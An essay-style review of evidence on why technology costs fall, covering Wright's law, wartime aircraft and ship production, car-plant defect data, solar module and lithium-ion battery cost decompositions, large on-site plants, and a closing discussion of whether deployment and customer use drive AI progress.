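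Even a correct learning rate may not stay constant, because a product's parts can improve at different speeds. Suppose that 60% of a machine's cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production and the other 40% never falls. After one doubling, a cost of 100 becomes 88, the same as on a simple curve with a 12% learning rate. After two doublings, the machine costs 78 and the simple curve gives 77, a difference too small to detect in real data. After ten doublings, the machine costs 46 and the simple curve gives 28. Electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen, are a likely example. Ouassou and colleagues describe a model in which one component, with a learning rate of 18%, makes up 51% of a cell's cost at first and 24% once makers have built 1,000 times as many cells. Slower-improving parts take up a growing share of the cost, so the learning rate of the whole cell falls.

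### Progress by the calendar and by patents

Other researchers leave production out. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, plotted the quality of several technologies against the date. The best mechanical clocks became about twice as accurate every thirty years from the fourteenth century to the 1920s. Steam engines also improved fairly steadily until about 1850, when the laws of thermodynamics and the strength of materials began to limit their efficiency. Lienhard suggested that a generation of engineers neither demands nor absorbs more improvement in a device than it has come to expect.

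He did not record how many clocks or engines people had made, so his curves cannot show that production was irrelevant. The records for low temperatures are better evidence on this question. Between 1860 and 1933, researchers lowered the record from about 233 degrees above absolute zero to less than a third of a degree. Laboratories set most of these records, and researchers achieved the last ones with methods that had no mass market.

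Lafond and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Christopher Magee's group used yearly patent output as the measure of experience. Costs fell exponentially even in fields where patenting had not grown exponentially. The two laws should make different predictions in those fields, and time predicted costs better than patenting did. Patents are a doubtful stand-in for production, however, so the result weakens Wright's law less than it would if the researchers had counted units produced.

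Magee's group also uses patents to predict how fast a technology will improve, with a method described in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020). Patents cite earlier patents, and a patent is central if many chains of citation from older to newer patents pass through it. The researchers adjust the centrality scores so that they can compare patents from different years and fields, then average the scores for each technology. They fitted an equation relating this average to the measured yearly rate of improvement for 30 technologies, and they can apply it to any other technology whose patents they can identify.

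Of the patent measures they tried, centrality was by far the most accurate predictor of how fast a technology improves. A technology's place in the wider body of knowledge therefore seems closely related to its rate of improvement, which fits the idea that useful advances often come from other fields. However, thirty technologies is a small sample, and Schmookler's work suggests that patents are not independent of sales. The equation also gives each technology a single rate of improvement, so it cannot predict what would happen if people bought twice as much.

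### When growth slows

Most of the evidence above comes from years of rapid growth, which cannot continue indefinitely. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) forecast deployment with S-curves in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*. Their median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 85 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, with a 90% range from 18 trillion to 290 trillion.

As growth slows, the two laws' predictions will diverge. With the solar figures above, both predict that module costs fall by about 12% a year while total output grows by 32%. If growth slows to 5%, Wright's law predicts a fall of about 2% a year (0.38 × 0.05), while Moore's law still predicts 12%. A few years of data would then be enough to tell which law forecasts better.

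Choosing between them as explanations would still be harder, because costs might also fall more slowly if solar modules were near the lowest cost their design allows, or if firms were spending less on research in a mature market. American arms production in the Second World War provides a clearer test.

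## Wartime production and factory records

Armies buy weapons when they need them, whether or not the price has fallen. The Second World War therefore let economists study how production affects cost when cost has little effect on demand.

American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and American factories made about two-thirds of all the war equipment that the two sides produced. Lafond and colleagues report that in 1940 price was one of twelve criteria for placing a contract. By March 1942 only three were left: fast delivery, keeping the best factories for the hardest products, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery. A board that reviewed the army's buying in 1943 noted that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

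Cost still mattered a little. Officials may have preferred the cheaper of two similar planes, and a firm that performed well could expect further orders. But the army needed bombers, trucks and ammunition all at once, and most capable factories were already working near their limit, so it had little room to choose suppliers by cost.

Orders also fell when needs changed, which helps separate the effect of experience from that of time in a way that steady peacetime growth does not. Ford began building the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output reached 400 a month by September, dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to its peak. Labour hours per car kept falling even after output dropped, whereas they should have risen if high volume alone had kept them low. Plotted against the total built on logarithmic scales, they lie close to Wright's straight line. The M-20 alone cannot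 show that experience was the cause, because hours would also have kept falling if Ford's methods had simply improved with time.

### Experience and the time trend

Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of records. The most detailed has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit. Of these, 124 cover aircraft, 5 cover ships, and the other 23, from Ford's archives, mostly cover motor vehicles. Another has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 products, taken from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The broadest has 10 indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches.

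The experience figures for the last two sets depend on an estimate of prewar production. Factories built about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it, so each aircraft model was assumed to start with prior experience equal to a fifth of its wartime output. For the P-61 fighter, with 680 built, that meant 136 planes.

They then fitted an equation of this form to all the products in a set together:

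Δ log(cost) = -a - b × Δ log(experience) + c × Δ log(output)

Here Δ means the change from one period to the next. The time trend, a, is the monthly fall in cost that happens regardless of how much a factory produces. The exponent in Wright's law is b, and c allows for economies of scale. In Nordhaus's equations, the measured slope is misleading partly because falling prices raise sales. When military needs determine demand, that effect is close to zero, so a regression can estimate a and b directly.

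The table gives the results without the output term, which turned out to matter very little.

| Records | Monthly fall in cost | Learning rate if one ignores the trend | Learning rate allowing for the trend | Time trend per month | Trend's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 6.6% | 16% | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 7% | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
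| Contract prices, 7 of the 10 indices | 0.8% | 12% | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

In the labour records, for example, experience grew by about 20% a month. Multiplying that by the exponent of 0.217 gives a monthly fall of 4.4%, and the time trend adds the other 2.2%. Averaging across the three sets, Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and exogenous progress mattered about equally. The two learning-rate columns also support Nordhaus's warning, since ignoring the trend nearly doubles the apparent learning rate for the 523 products.

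Labour hours fell much faster than the other two measures, partly because most of the labour-hour series are for aircraft, which improved quickly. New machinery may also have reduced labour more than it reduced costs. Unit costs are the better guide to whether production makes a technology cheaper, and they show the smallest effect of experience.

Some of the products in these averages became much cheaper as experience grew, while others hardly did. The prices that the army's Quartermaster branch paid for clothing and other common goods rose during the war, and the researchers left that branch out of the price regression. For medical and chemical supplies, the estimated effect of experience changed sign once they allowed for a time trend. When they gave each branch its own trend, the estimated effect of experience on prices disappeared, though the margin of error was wide. The labour results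 held up under the same check. Lafond and colleagues therefore advise governments to check whether a product's cost has historically been linked to experience before subsidising it.

### What the estimates leave open

The estimated effect of experience in these regressions may include the effect of research. Wartime research grew very fast, and Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product. If research reduced costs and grew alongside production, some of its effect would appear in the estimate for experience and some in the time trend. However, much military research aimed to improve weapons, which may have made them more expensive to build.

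The time trend is just as hard to interpret. A fall of 2.2% a month is about 23% a year, far faster than the background progress of about 3% that seemed plausible for peacetime products. The trend probably includes the effect of new factories and machines that firms would not have had without war orders, and it may also include what an industry learned from making other products. Lafond and colleagues added total war spending to the regression to capture such spillovers, but the effects were inconsistent and rarely significant. At least some of the half that they call exogenous may still have depended on demand, although not on experience with the particular product.

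Contracts also gave firms little reason to cut costs. The government renegotiated most large contracts afterwards to cover the costs a firm could demonstrate plus a "fair profit", typically between 5% and 13%. A firm that cut its costs could lose most of the gain. Peacetime producers who keep what they save might learn faster, but they rarely face the same pressure to deliver.

### Ships and bombers

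Studies of single products give some idea of what "experience" consisted of. American yards completed 2,458 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, between December 1941 and December 1944. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the steep fall in labour hours per ship to what workers and yards learned from building them. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used investment records from the National Archives and found that the estimated rate of learning depended heavily on whether the estimate included new equipment. According to Lafond and colleagues' summary, most of the gain in output per worker came from that equipment. Thompson also found that yards achieved part of the gain by building worse ships.

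This weakens the case for learning by doing more than it weakens the case for demand, because nobody would have equipped the yards so heavily without orders for thousands of ships. But a yard that began later could have bought the same equipment.

New equipment explains much less at Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which built nearly all of the company's 6,981 B-17 bombers. Mishina (1999), in *Learning by New Experiences*, followed the plant month by month. The five aircraft it delivered in September 1941 took 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 each aircraft took 15,316 hours, 89% fewer. The price fell less, from $242,200 for the first mass-produced B-17 to $144,824 for the last, because most of the cost of an aircraft is materials.

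Mishina argues against the usual explanations. Boeing had most of its wartime plant and equipment in place by the end of 1941, designed to build 75 aircraft a month, and the same plant delivered 362 in March 1944. The aircraft did not get simpler, because the army kept asking for more guns. Nor did the workers become more skilled. The number of direct workers peaked in February 1942, the experienced men enlisted or became supervisors, and Boeing replaced them with people new to factory work, including about 16,000 women by early 1944. Many of these new workers had been in the job for only a year or two when the plant set its records.

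He concludes that the plant had become better at organising work. Better templates and written procedures made parts fit the first time, which saved a great deal of rework. Managers split the aircraft into more sub-assemblies so that more people could work on it at once, and timed deliveries between sections so that parts did not pile up. The average time an airframe spent in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944. The production planning staff grew from 200 in 1939 to nearly 3,000 in 1945, although the later figure includes people working on another bomber, the B-29.

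When Boeing began to cut B-17 output in 1944, hours per aircraft stopped falling and then rose, reaching 21,357 in December. A curve based on total output cannot explain this, because the total was still growing. Mishina got a better fit by measuring experience as the highest monthly output the plant had yet reached. With both measures in the equation, the exponent on total output fell to 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, while the exponent on record output was 0.44. In his account, a plant learns when it has to do something new and learns very little from repeating last month's work. Arrow had drawn a similar conclusion from psychologists' research.

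The M-20 contradicts this, since its hours kept falling after output dropped. Lafond and colleagues also report that the B-17 pattern does not hold across the products they studied. Boeing was converting the plant to the B-29 at the time, and Mishina concedes that the confusion could have hidden some learning. The B-17 episode is better evidence about who held the knowledge than about what generally happens when output falls.

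### Plants short of capacity

Older studies of aircraft plants had another weakness, which Ilzetzki (2023) set out to fix in *Learning by Necessity*. The military based the number of bombers it ordered on strategic needs, but it gave the orders to the plants it expected to deliver fastest. A plant that was already improving would therefore get more work, and its continued improvement would look like a result of that work. Ilzetzki found clear signs of this bias in the standard regressions.

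He solved this by predicting each production line's output from the national output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft, such as fighters or bombers. If the generals suddenly wanted more bombers, every bomber plant would tend to get more orders, however well it was doing. He applied this method to monthly records from 61 plants that made 83 models. In the average plant, 1% more demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent. He measured output relative to both labour and capital and adjusted for machines running more hours a day, so extra shifts alone don't explain the gain.

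The effect was much larger in plants that were already near full capacity when the war began. In the year after demand rose by 1%, their productivity grew 60% to 100% more than that of plants with spare capacity. Ilzetzki measured how close plants were to capacity in several ways, including how many shifts they ran, how long their employees worked, and whether local labour was scarce. He suggests that plants without idle machines to switch on must find better methods to meet new orders.

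The stretched plants were more likely to replace near-handmade production with production lines, although the evidence for this is only suggestive. In the six months after demand rose, they moved about 10% of their production hours to outside feeder plants. Absenteeism rose less in the stretched plants than in plants with shorter working weeks.

This fits Mishina's account of Boeing, and it narrows the kind of demand that helps to demand that strains a factory's capacity. A few enthusiasts buying a product that its maker can easily supply don't create that strain. Model T buyers did in 1909, when Ford had to stop taking orders, but by then the car was already good value.

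### A year in a car factory

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) uses more detailed factory data than the wartime records provide. A large carmaker supplied a year of data on all of the roughly 190,000 cars built at one assembly plant, with hundreds of operations recorded for each. The plant had just redesigned its main model and reorganised its workers into teams, so nearly everyone was starting again.

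In the opening weeks, the plant's system logged about 70 defects per car during assembly. Eight weeks later the figure was about 20, and by the end of the year it was about 10. Each doubling of total output cut defects by about 19%. Once the researchers allowed for output, the passage of time did not reduce defects. Unlike in the shipyards, new equipment cannot explain the improvement, because the machinery stayed much the same all year.

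Seven weeks after the start, the plant added a second shift of new workers, who had spent one week watching the people already on the line. The new shift made slightly fewer errors than the experienced one from the beginning. If only the original workers had held the skill, the newcomers should have begun at about 70 defects per car. The same workstations tended to have problems on both shifts, and the worst fifth of them produced more than 80% of all defects. Absences had little effect on the defect rate.

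Levitt and colleagues infer that most of the knowledge was built into the plant itself through adjusted tools, altered workstations and changed procedures. Teams wrote problems on a whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers fixed what they could at reasonable cost. Production revealed the problems, but people had to act on them, so a factory that made as many cars without this system might have learned much less.

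Knowledge moved less easily between products than between people. When the plant introduced a second variant of the car, its defect rate started far above the first variant's and took four weeks to fall to the same level. A third variant still had about 16 defects per car at the end of the year, twice as many as the others. Its arrival also raised defects on the first variant by nearly 30% for a few weeks, probably because it took up the time of the people who solved problems. These setbacks occurred even though all three variants shared the same basic platform.

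The gains were modest but worthwhile. Each defect was associated with about 48 cents in early warranty claims, so removing about 60 defects per car saved the company nearly $29 a car. This excludes later repairs and any extra customers would pay for a better-built car.

### Forgetting

In Wright's law, experience is permanent, so a unit made thirty years ago counts as much as one made yesterday. If producers forget what they have learned, early production matters less in the long run than the formula implies.

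Levitt and colleagues tested this with a stock of experience that shrinks from week to week:

E(t) = δ × [E(t-1) + q(t-1)]

Here E is experience, q is the number of cars made in a week and δ (delta) is the share of experience that survives the week. The estimates of δ range from about 0.93 to 0.97, so the plant lost 3% to 7% of its experience every week. Without new production, only 3% to 20% would be left after a 45-week year.

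If a plant with δ at 0.965 makes the same number of cars every week, its stock of experience levels off at about 28 weeks' output, where the weekly loss equals the weekly addition. With forgetting this fast, a plant that starts late but produces at the same rate as an older one soon catches up, and a plant that opened two years ago has about as much experience as one that opened twenty years ago.

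The evidence for such fast forgetting is weaker than the arithmetic. Adding forgetting to the model hardly improved the fit to the car plant's records. Mishina reports that Linda Argote and her co-authors found similarly fast losses in the Liberty shipyards, where only about 3% of knowledge survived a year and staff turnover explained little of the loss. He objects that such a result needs an account of who knew what and how they could lose it so quickly. Lafond and colleagues also let experience fade in the war data, but this shifted only a little of the credit from experience to the time trend.

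Aircraft makers are a standard case of organisational forgetting, because they build few units and their orders come and go. Levitt and colleagues cite the economist Lanier Benkard's study of Lockheed airliner production, *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), for the idea that an organisation's knowledge depreciates. But according to Lafond and colleagues, Benkard also found that some of what Lockheed learned from one generation of airliner helped it build the next.

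### From a few years to several decades

Wartime learning was far too fast to continue. At the average pace in the labour records, hours per unit fell by more than half each year, and ten years at that pace would have cut the B-17 from 142,837 hours to about 50. In Young's model, learning about any one design runs out, and the car plant shows some sign of this. By the last year of its previous model, which it had made for more than six years, the defect rate was low and barely changing. Rapid gains resumed only after the company redesigned the car.

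Progress over decades depends largely on such redesigns, and the war data contain few of them, because the government wanted large numbers of standard weapons. The B-17, however, went through both redesign and standardized production. Its speed and cruising altitude improved steadily over the first 134 aircraft, which Boeing built between 1935 and 1941. Boeing then froze the basic design and built 6,847 more. These took far less labour to build but cruised no faster or higher. Combat reports led to hundreds of further changes, most of them to the guns and other added equipment, so learning by using continued without altering the basic aircraft.

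The earlier phase also looks more like early adoption. Boeing's prototype crashed during its first official test flight, and the army gave the main contract to a rival. The army still ordered 13 test aircraft from Boeing, while critics in Congress complained that the bomber was too big and too expensive. Five years later, the B-17 was one of the country's few proven bombers. That small order for an unproven aircraft probably did more for the design than the thousands of orders that followed, though it is impossible to know whether another firm's bomber would have filled the gap.

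Only Ilzetzki's work follows the effects of wartime production much beyond the war. Plants that had built a lot of aircraft took out more patents over the next decade, but only if they had been working near full capacity. But jet engines, which transformed aviation in those years, did not develop from the production of propeller bombers.

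## Engineering studies of what lowered costs

Wartime and factory records show how fast costs fell as output grew, but few show which changes produced the savings. To find out, some engineers list everything that goes into a product's cost, trace how each item changed over the years, and then ask whether laboratory research, a larger factory or practice on the production line was responsible.

### Progress before the first sale

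Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly while nobody was producing them commercially. Learning from commercial production therefore cannot explain these gains. Funk and Magee credit deliberate research that created new materials, changed manufacturing processes and made product features smaller, as chip makers do when they shrink transistors.

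These cases show that a technology can improve before it has customers. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved. The researchers developing these technologies may have hoped for later sales, so the cases do not show that progress would continue without any prospect of a market. Funk and Magee add that the same mechanisms can continue after sales begin, and call for research comparing them with learning from production.

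Ouassou and colleagues note that a technology's cost does not generally follow a learning curve until the technology is on the market, and may even rise at first. Some modellers therefore hold the cost constant until production passes a threshold.

Yet progress before that point can lower costs as much as a large increase in production. Under Wright's law, halving the cost of the first unit halves the cost of every later unit. At a 20% learning rate, producers would need to make nearly nine times as many units to get the same saving from experience.

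### Taking apart the cost of a solar module

Solar modules, the panels of silicon cells that turn sunlight into electricity, became about 20% cheaper with each doubling of total capacity from the 1970s. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, worked out where the savings came from. Their analysis starts in 1980, when use on the ground overtook use in space, which had required higher-quality modules.

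The table gives some of their estimates for a typical module, with costs in 2015 dollars. A wafer is the thin slice of silicon that becomes a cell, and yield is the share of production that is usable.

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per watt | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
| Share of sunlight converted | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Wafer thickness (thousandths of a millimetre) | 500 | 300 | 180 |
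| Wafer area (square centimetres) | 90 | 156 | 243 |
| Yield | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| Typical factory output a year (megawatts) | 1 | 13 | 1,000 |

Their cost model, slightly simplified, is

C = (A × s + A × m + f × K^(-0.27)) / (w × A × η × y)

C is the cost per watt, A is the area of a wafer, and s and m are the costs of silicon and other materials per unit of area. The factory cost per wafer, f, covers labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment in a plant of standard size. K is the actual plant's size relative to that standard, and doubling K cuts the factory cost per wafer by 17%. In the denominator, η (eta) is the share of sunlight converted to electricity, y is the yield and w is a constant that converts area into watts.

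Higher efficiency or yield lowers every cost in the formula, because both divide the whole numerator. A larger wafer saves only on factory costs, because it needs proportionately more silicon and other materials.

Dividing the savings among causes is harder, because the variables all changed together. Suppose a product costs $100 and two improvements each halve its cost, leaving it at $25. Whichever improvement one counts first seems to save $50 and the other only $25. Kavlak and colleagues avoid this by calculating

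saving from one variable = L × ln(factor by which that variable alone cuts the cost)

L = (old cost - new cost) / (ln(old cost) - ln(new cost))

In the example, L is $54.10, and each improvement accounts for $37.50 of the saving. For solar modules, the researchers make this calculation separately for silicon, other materials and factory costs, then add up the results. The cost per watt fell by $25 between 1980 and 2001, and about $6 of that came from the rise in efficiency from 8% to 13%.

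Efficiency was the largest source of savings in those years, at 24%. Cheaper non-silicon materials contributed 22%, cheaper silicon 18% and using less silicon 15%. Between 2001 and 2012, plant size was the largest source, at 36%. The researchers suggest that costs fell steadily for three decades partly because the savings came from so many sources. When one part of the module improved slowly, others made up for it, unlike in a design where one bottleneck limits progress.

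### Research, scale and practice

Kavlak and colleagues then assigned each saving to a cause. They counted an improvement as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, which covered efficiency, wafer area and the amount of silicon in each wafer. Savings from larger factories and bulk purchases counted as economies of scale. They attributed the rise in yield to learning by doing, meaning small improvements that came from repeating routine production. They split the savings on non-silicon materials equally between research and scale.

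The shares for the whole period are theirs, except the remainder listed as "other". The shares for the two shorter periods are sums of their itemised savings, and rounding affects the totals.

| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and private research | 61% | 43% | 59% |
| Economies of scale | 19% | 47% | 22% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other | 13% | 4% | 12% |

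The last column mostly reflects the early years, because the cost fell by $25 a watt before 2001 and by only $3 afterwards. The later fall was faster in percentage terms, at about 11% a year compared with 9%. Weighting the two periods by percentage fall instead of dollars puts the contribution of research at about 54% and that of scale at about 30%.

Learning by doing accounts for a small share of the cost decline on any reasonable reading. The most generous case that Kavlak and colleagues consider credits it with half of the savings from larger wafers and from using less silicon, which raises its share to about 20%. A 2006 study by Nemet also found a limited role for it. Using the 20% fall in cost per doubling of production as a measure of what workers and managers learned from routine production would therefore greatly overstate that learning.

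Scale's share of the cost decline is less certain. For 1980 to 2001, Nemet attributed 46% of the decline to plant size, while Kavlak and colleagues attributed 8%. Nemet assumed that all costs fall as factories grow, but Kavlak and colleagues assumed this only for costs other than materials. The second assumption seems more realistic, because a bigger factory needs just as much glass per panel, although it may get a discount on the glass.

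### How much did buyers contribute?

Sales also make large factories and private research worthwhile, so the share for learning by doing understates what buyers contributed. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar power, produced about 60% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. They add the shares for scale and learning by doing to half the share for research, because private and public research spending were similar. The same method gives about 57% for 1980 to 2001 and 75% for 2001 to 2012. If private research had contributed nothing, which they consider unlikely, the policies' share for the full period would still be roughly a third.

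This is good evidence that a growing market was a major cause of cheaper solar power. It is weaker evidence for the effect of the policies, because the calculation attributes every large factory and all private research to them, and firms would have built some factories and done some research without subsidies. The method divides the savings that occurred among their causes, but it can't show what firms would have done with fewer orders.

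Martin Green (2019) raises a different objection in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, where he argues that the method overlooks chance interactions of people and events, without which solar modules would probably still be expensive. If he is right, research and scale lowered the cost only because particular people happened to be in a position to pursue them. This is a version of the destination claim, but one history of solar power is not enough to test it.

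### Improvements that solar makers borrowed

Some of the savings came from other industries. Until the mid-2000s, solar firms mainly used silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected, so they benefited from a supply that their own customers had not paid for. Solar demand for purified silicon overtook chip makers' demand around 2006, and the resulting shortage raised prices until suppliers expanded. Savings from another industry can therefore run out as the industry using them grows.

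Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry account for at most 23% of the cost decline. They get this figure by adding the savings from cheaper silicon, larger wafers and changes in basic factory costs.

In a later study from Trancik's group, *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025) list 81 innovations that have affected the cost of solar power since 1970. They trace many of these to other fields, including semiconductors, electronics, metallurgy and petroleum, but warn that their data cannot show how much these borrowed ideas mattered overall. Many of the improvements to modules entered commercial use in the 1970s and 1980s, when factories were tiny.

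Manufacturers used to slice silicon with a saw that turned much of it into dust. Wire saws, borrowed from another industry and brought into use in the 1980s, wasted less and cut faster. The researchers estimate that switching to them would have lowered the 1980 cost of a module from $29 to $24 a watt, with 88% of the saving coming from using less silicon. The earlier ceiling of 23% on other industries' contribution leaves out savings from using less silicon, so the true figure could be higher.

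Wire saws took years to deliver their full savings. Early versions cut thin wafers slowly, and thin wafers were harder to handle and more likely to end up as waste. Until the mid-1990s, the wire and abrasives also cost more than the supplies for the old saws. Manufacturers had to work out the right wire speed, wire tension and mixture of abrasives. Solar firms also borrowed a technique from electronics for printing metal contacts onto cells, but most existing silver pastes didn't suit a silicon surface, so researchers had to develop new ones.

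In the later study, Kavlak and colleagues argue that policies supporting the solar market were critical because borrowed inventions needed so much adaptation. This is plausible, and it means that using progress from outside an industry sometimes takes effort. But adaptation requires a working industry with money for engineering, which is a smaller requirement than mass adoption.

By 2025 solar plants were cheaper to build than fossil-fuel or nuclear plants for daytime power in most places, according to Woodwell Climate Research Center (2026). Expensive batteries limit how well solar power competes after dark.

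### Lithium-ion batteries

The price of lithium-ion cells, per unit of energy they can store, has also fallen, by about 97% since they went on sale in 1991. In *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) applied the solar method to cells from the late 1990s and the early 2010s. They studied one standard size of cylindrical cell so that the comparison would be fair. Much of their information came from reports by people who had opened commercial cells and examined the parts.

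About 38% of the fall in cost came from packing more charge into the same space. Ziegler and colleagues' figures imply that the usable charge in a cell roughly doubled, from 1.4 to 3.0 ampere-hours, so the metal can and safety parts cost about 60% less per unit of stored energy, even though their price per cell fell only 16%, from 56 to 47 cents. Cheaper materials for the cathode, the positive side of the cell, contributed another 18% of the fall, and lower costs other than materials contributed 14%.

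Ziegler and colleagues estimate that public and private research, mostly in chemistry and materials science, produced more than half of the total fall in cost. Scale contributed less, although typical plants grew from about 27 million to 120 million cells a year.

These gains came after the battery went on the market. Ziegler told MIT News that some analysts had expected research to matter less by then, but that it was "still the biggest contributor to cost reduction." So production experience doesn't necessarily become the main source of progress once a product is on sale. But sales may still have mattered a good deal, since the battery study doesn't separate research funded by sales from research funded by governments.

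The records end in 2015, so they can't show whether scale became more important later, as it did for solar modules after 2001.

Battery engineers can combine many different electrode materials and electrolytes, the substances that carry charge between the electrodes, and Ziegler and colleagues think this variety may help explain batteries' rapid progress. They also warn that markets favour established designs and that governments may need to prevent lock-in from happening too early, though they did not study a case in which a better battery lost out. If they are right, heavy early purchases of one design could lower its cost quickly while making it harder for a better one to get started.

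### Large plants built on site

Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that became more expensive as builders gained experience, though researchers dispute how general the pattern was. One possible reason is stricter safety rules. Ouassou and colleagues note that such rules can raise the cost of an energy technology, much as pollution controls raised the cost of American coal plants after 1970.

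Poor cost estimates are another problem with very large projects. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for planners of fusion plants, which would generate electricity by joining light atoms. Studies of large industrial and nuclear projects show that early estimates are systematically poor guides to the final cost, and that average overruns grow as design and construction proceed.

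Cost overruns don't by themselves show that costs rise with experience, because a reactor could cost twice its estimate and still be cheaper than the last one. But frequent overruns do suggest that builders are solving new problems at each site, so they have less chance to improve by repeating the same work.

The builders of the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, an American fusion device, had this trouble. Costs rose far above early estimates that outsiders had checked, and the project was canceled. Later reviews found that planners had severely underestimated how hard the new components would be to make, and how much rework and quality control they would need. Boeing could spread the cost of learning to avoid rework over thousands of B-17s, but the stellarator's builders were making only one device and could not apply what they had learned to another.

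Fusion planners nevertheless rely on future learning. Woodruff and colleagues report industry and investor forecasts that the first commercial plants, in the 2030s, will produce electricity at $150 to $200 per megawatt-hour. Prices of $60 to $100 would be plausible only after a lot of learning and growth. No commercial fusion plants exist yet, so nobody can estimate their learning rate from past costs. Some forecasters point instead to fast learning in comparable advanced materials, such as those in superconducting magnets. That is a reasonable guide to the magnets but a poor one to the whole plant, which also needs buildings, safety systems and years of work on site.

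### What kinds of product learn quickly

Factories mass-produce the modules for home solar systems and sell them around the world. Much of the rest of the system, such as the mounting frame, depends on the particular roof, and installers also have to design the system, wire it and get a permit. In the later solar study, Kavlak and colleagues report that module costs fell steeply, while all other costs fell more modestly.

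Many improvements to the rest of the system made installation more like factory work. Manufacturers combined parts that installers used to put together on the roof, and engineers introduced standard templates for electrical diagrams. Installers could not make every improvement themselves, because only a city or state can speed up its permits. This part of the study focuses on the United States, where installation is comparatively expensive, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

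Small, identical products also give engineers many more chances to improve them. A typical solar factory of 2012 made about 3.4 million modules a year, each with 72 cells, or roughly 240 million cells in all. Engineers can try a new method on some of the cells and soon see whether it works. By contrast, an industry that had built ten power plants at $1 billion each would have to build ten more to double its experience, which could cost another $10 billion and take many years. The next plant may also differ in its site, crew and rules, so part of what the builders learned will not apply.

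Economies of scale also work differently for the two kinds of product. Solar firms built bigger factories but kept making small modules, so they could lower costs without losing the benefits of repetition. A power company may also save money per kilowatt by building bigger reactors, but it needs fewer of them for the same amount of power and so has fewer chances to learn.

Experience tends to lower costs less for products whose cost is mostly energy or raw materials. Ouassou and colleagues describe a study of hydrogen production that used cost records going back to the 1940s and adjusted for plant size. Each doubling of capacity was associated with an 11% fall in the cost of building plants that make hydrogen from natural gas, and an 18% fall for plants that split water, though both estimates were very uncertain. The cost of the hydrogen itself hardly changed as capacity grew, because most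 of it was for gas, coal or electricity.

These features usually occur together, which makes it hard to tell which matters most. Solar modules and battery cells are small, standard and factory-made, and researchers chose to study them partly because their costs had fallen so far. Liberty ships and B-17 bombers help to separate size from repetition. They were large and complicated, yet the labour needed for each fell rapidly as builders made thousands of copies of a nearly fixed design. A large product can therefore improve quickly if its makers build many copies, but someone has to order enough of them, and ordering a billion-dollar plant is a much bigger commitment than ordering a solar panel.

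## Whether deployment drives progress in AI

A company that sells an AI model trains it once, at great expense, and then runs copies of it for its customers on large banks of computers. Making another copy teaches the company nothing, so there is no obvious unit to count when applying Wright's law. Deployment can still improve AI in other ways. Customers' payments can fund computing power for research, their conversations can become training data, their complaints can expose faults, and heavy use gives firms a reason to make each answer cheaper.

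Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. Neither stage strictly requires customers, as long as someone supplies the text, the tasks and the money.

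### The argument that skill needs practice

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that customers will remain indispensable to AI progress even after AI takes over the research. Reed is responding to people who expect AI to surpass humans in every field soon after it can do AI research by itself, inside a data centre with little contact with the rest of the economy. He thinks such an isolated system would become excellent at tests but disappointing at the work the tests are meant to measure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

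Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. A company called Mechanize builds practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and it says each one takes an engineer about a week and corrects a single failure observed in a leading model. If skill spread easily from one task to the next, laboratories would not need to buy such narrow tasks. Reed quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interprets the laboratories' behaviour the same way and has written that any rapid self-improvement of AI would have to be "broadly deployed".

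For most work, Reed continues, AI has nothing to practise on. Programming is an exception because its written record is the program itself. The internet has plenty of commentary on running a company or negotiating a treaty, but no step-by-step record of anyone doing it. Reed compares training on this to teaching a machine chess from commentary without any games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have had to put in tens of billions of hours to make up for its absence in training AI to program. A more efficient learner would not solve the problem, since it would still have nothing to learn from.

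Reed also doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. A laboratory that invents its own exercises can't be sure that success in them carries over to real use. On SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software projects, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept. Reed also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that what customers want becomes known only when they choose. In his view, even a perfect simulator would lack that information until a product was on sale.

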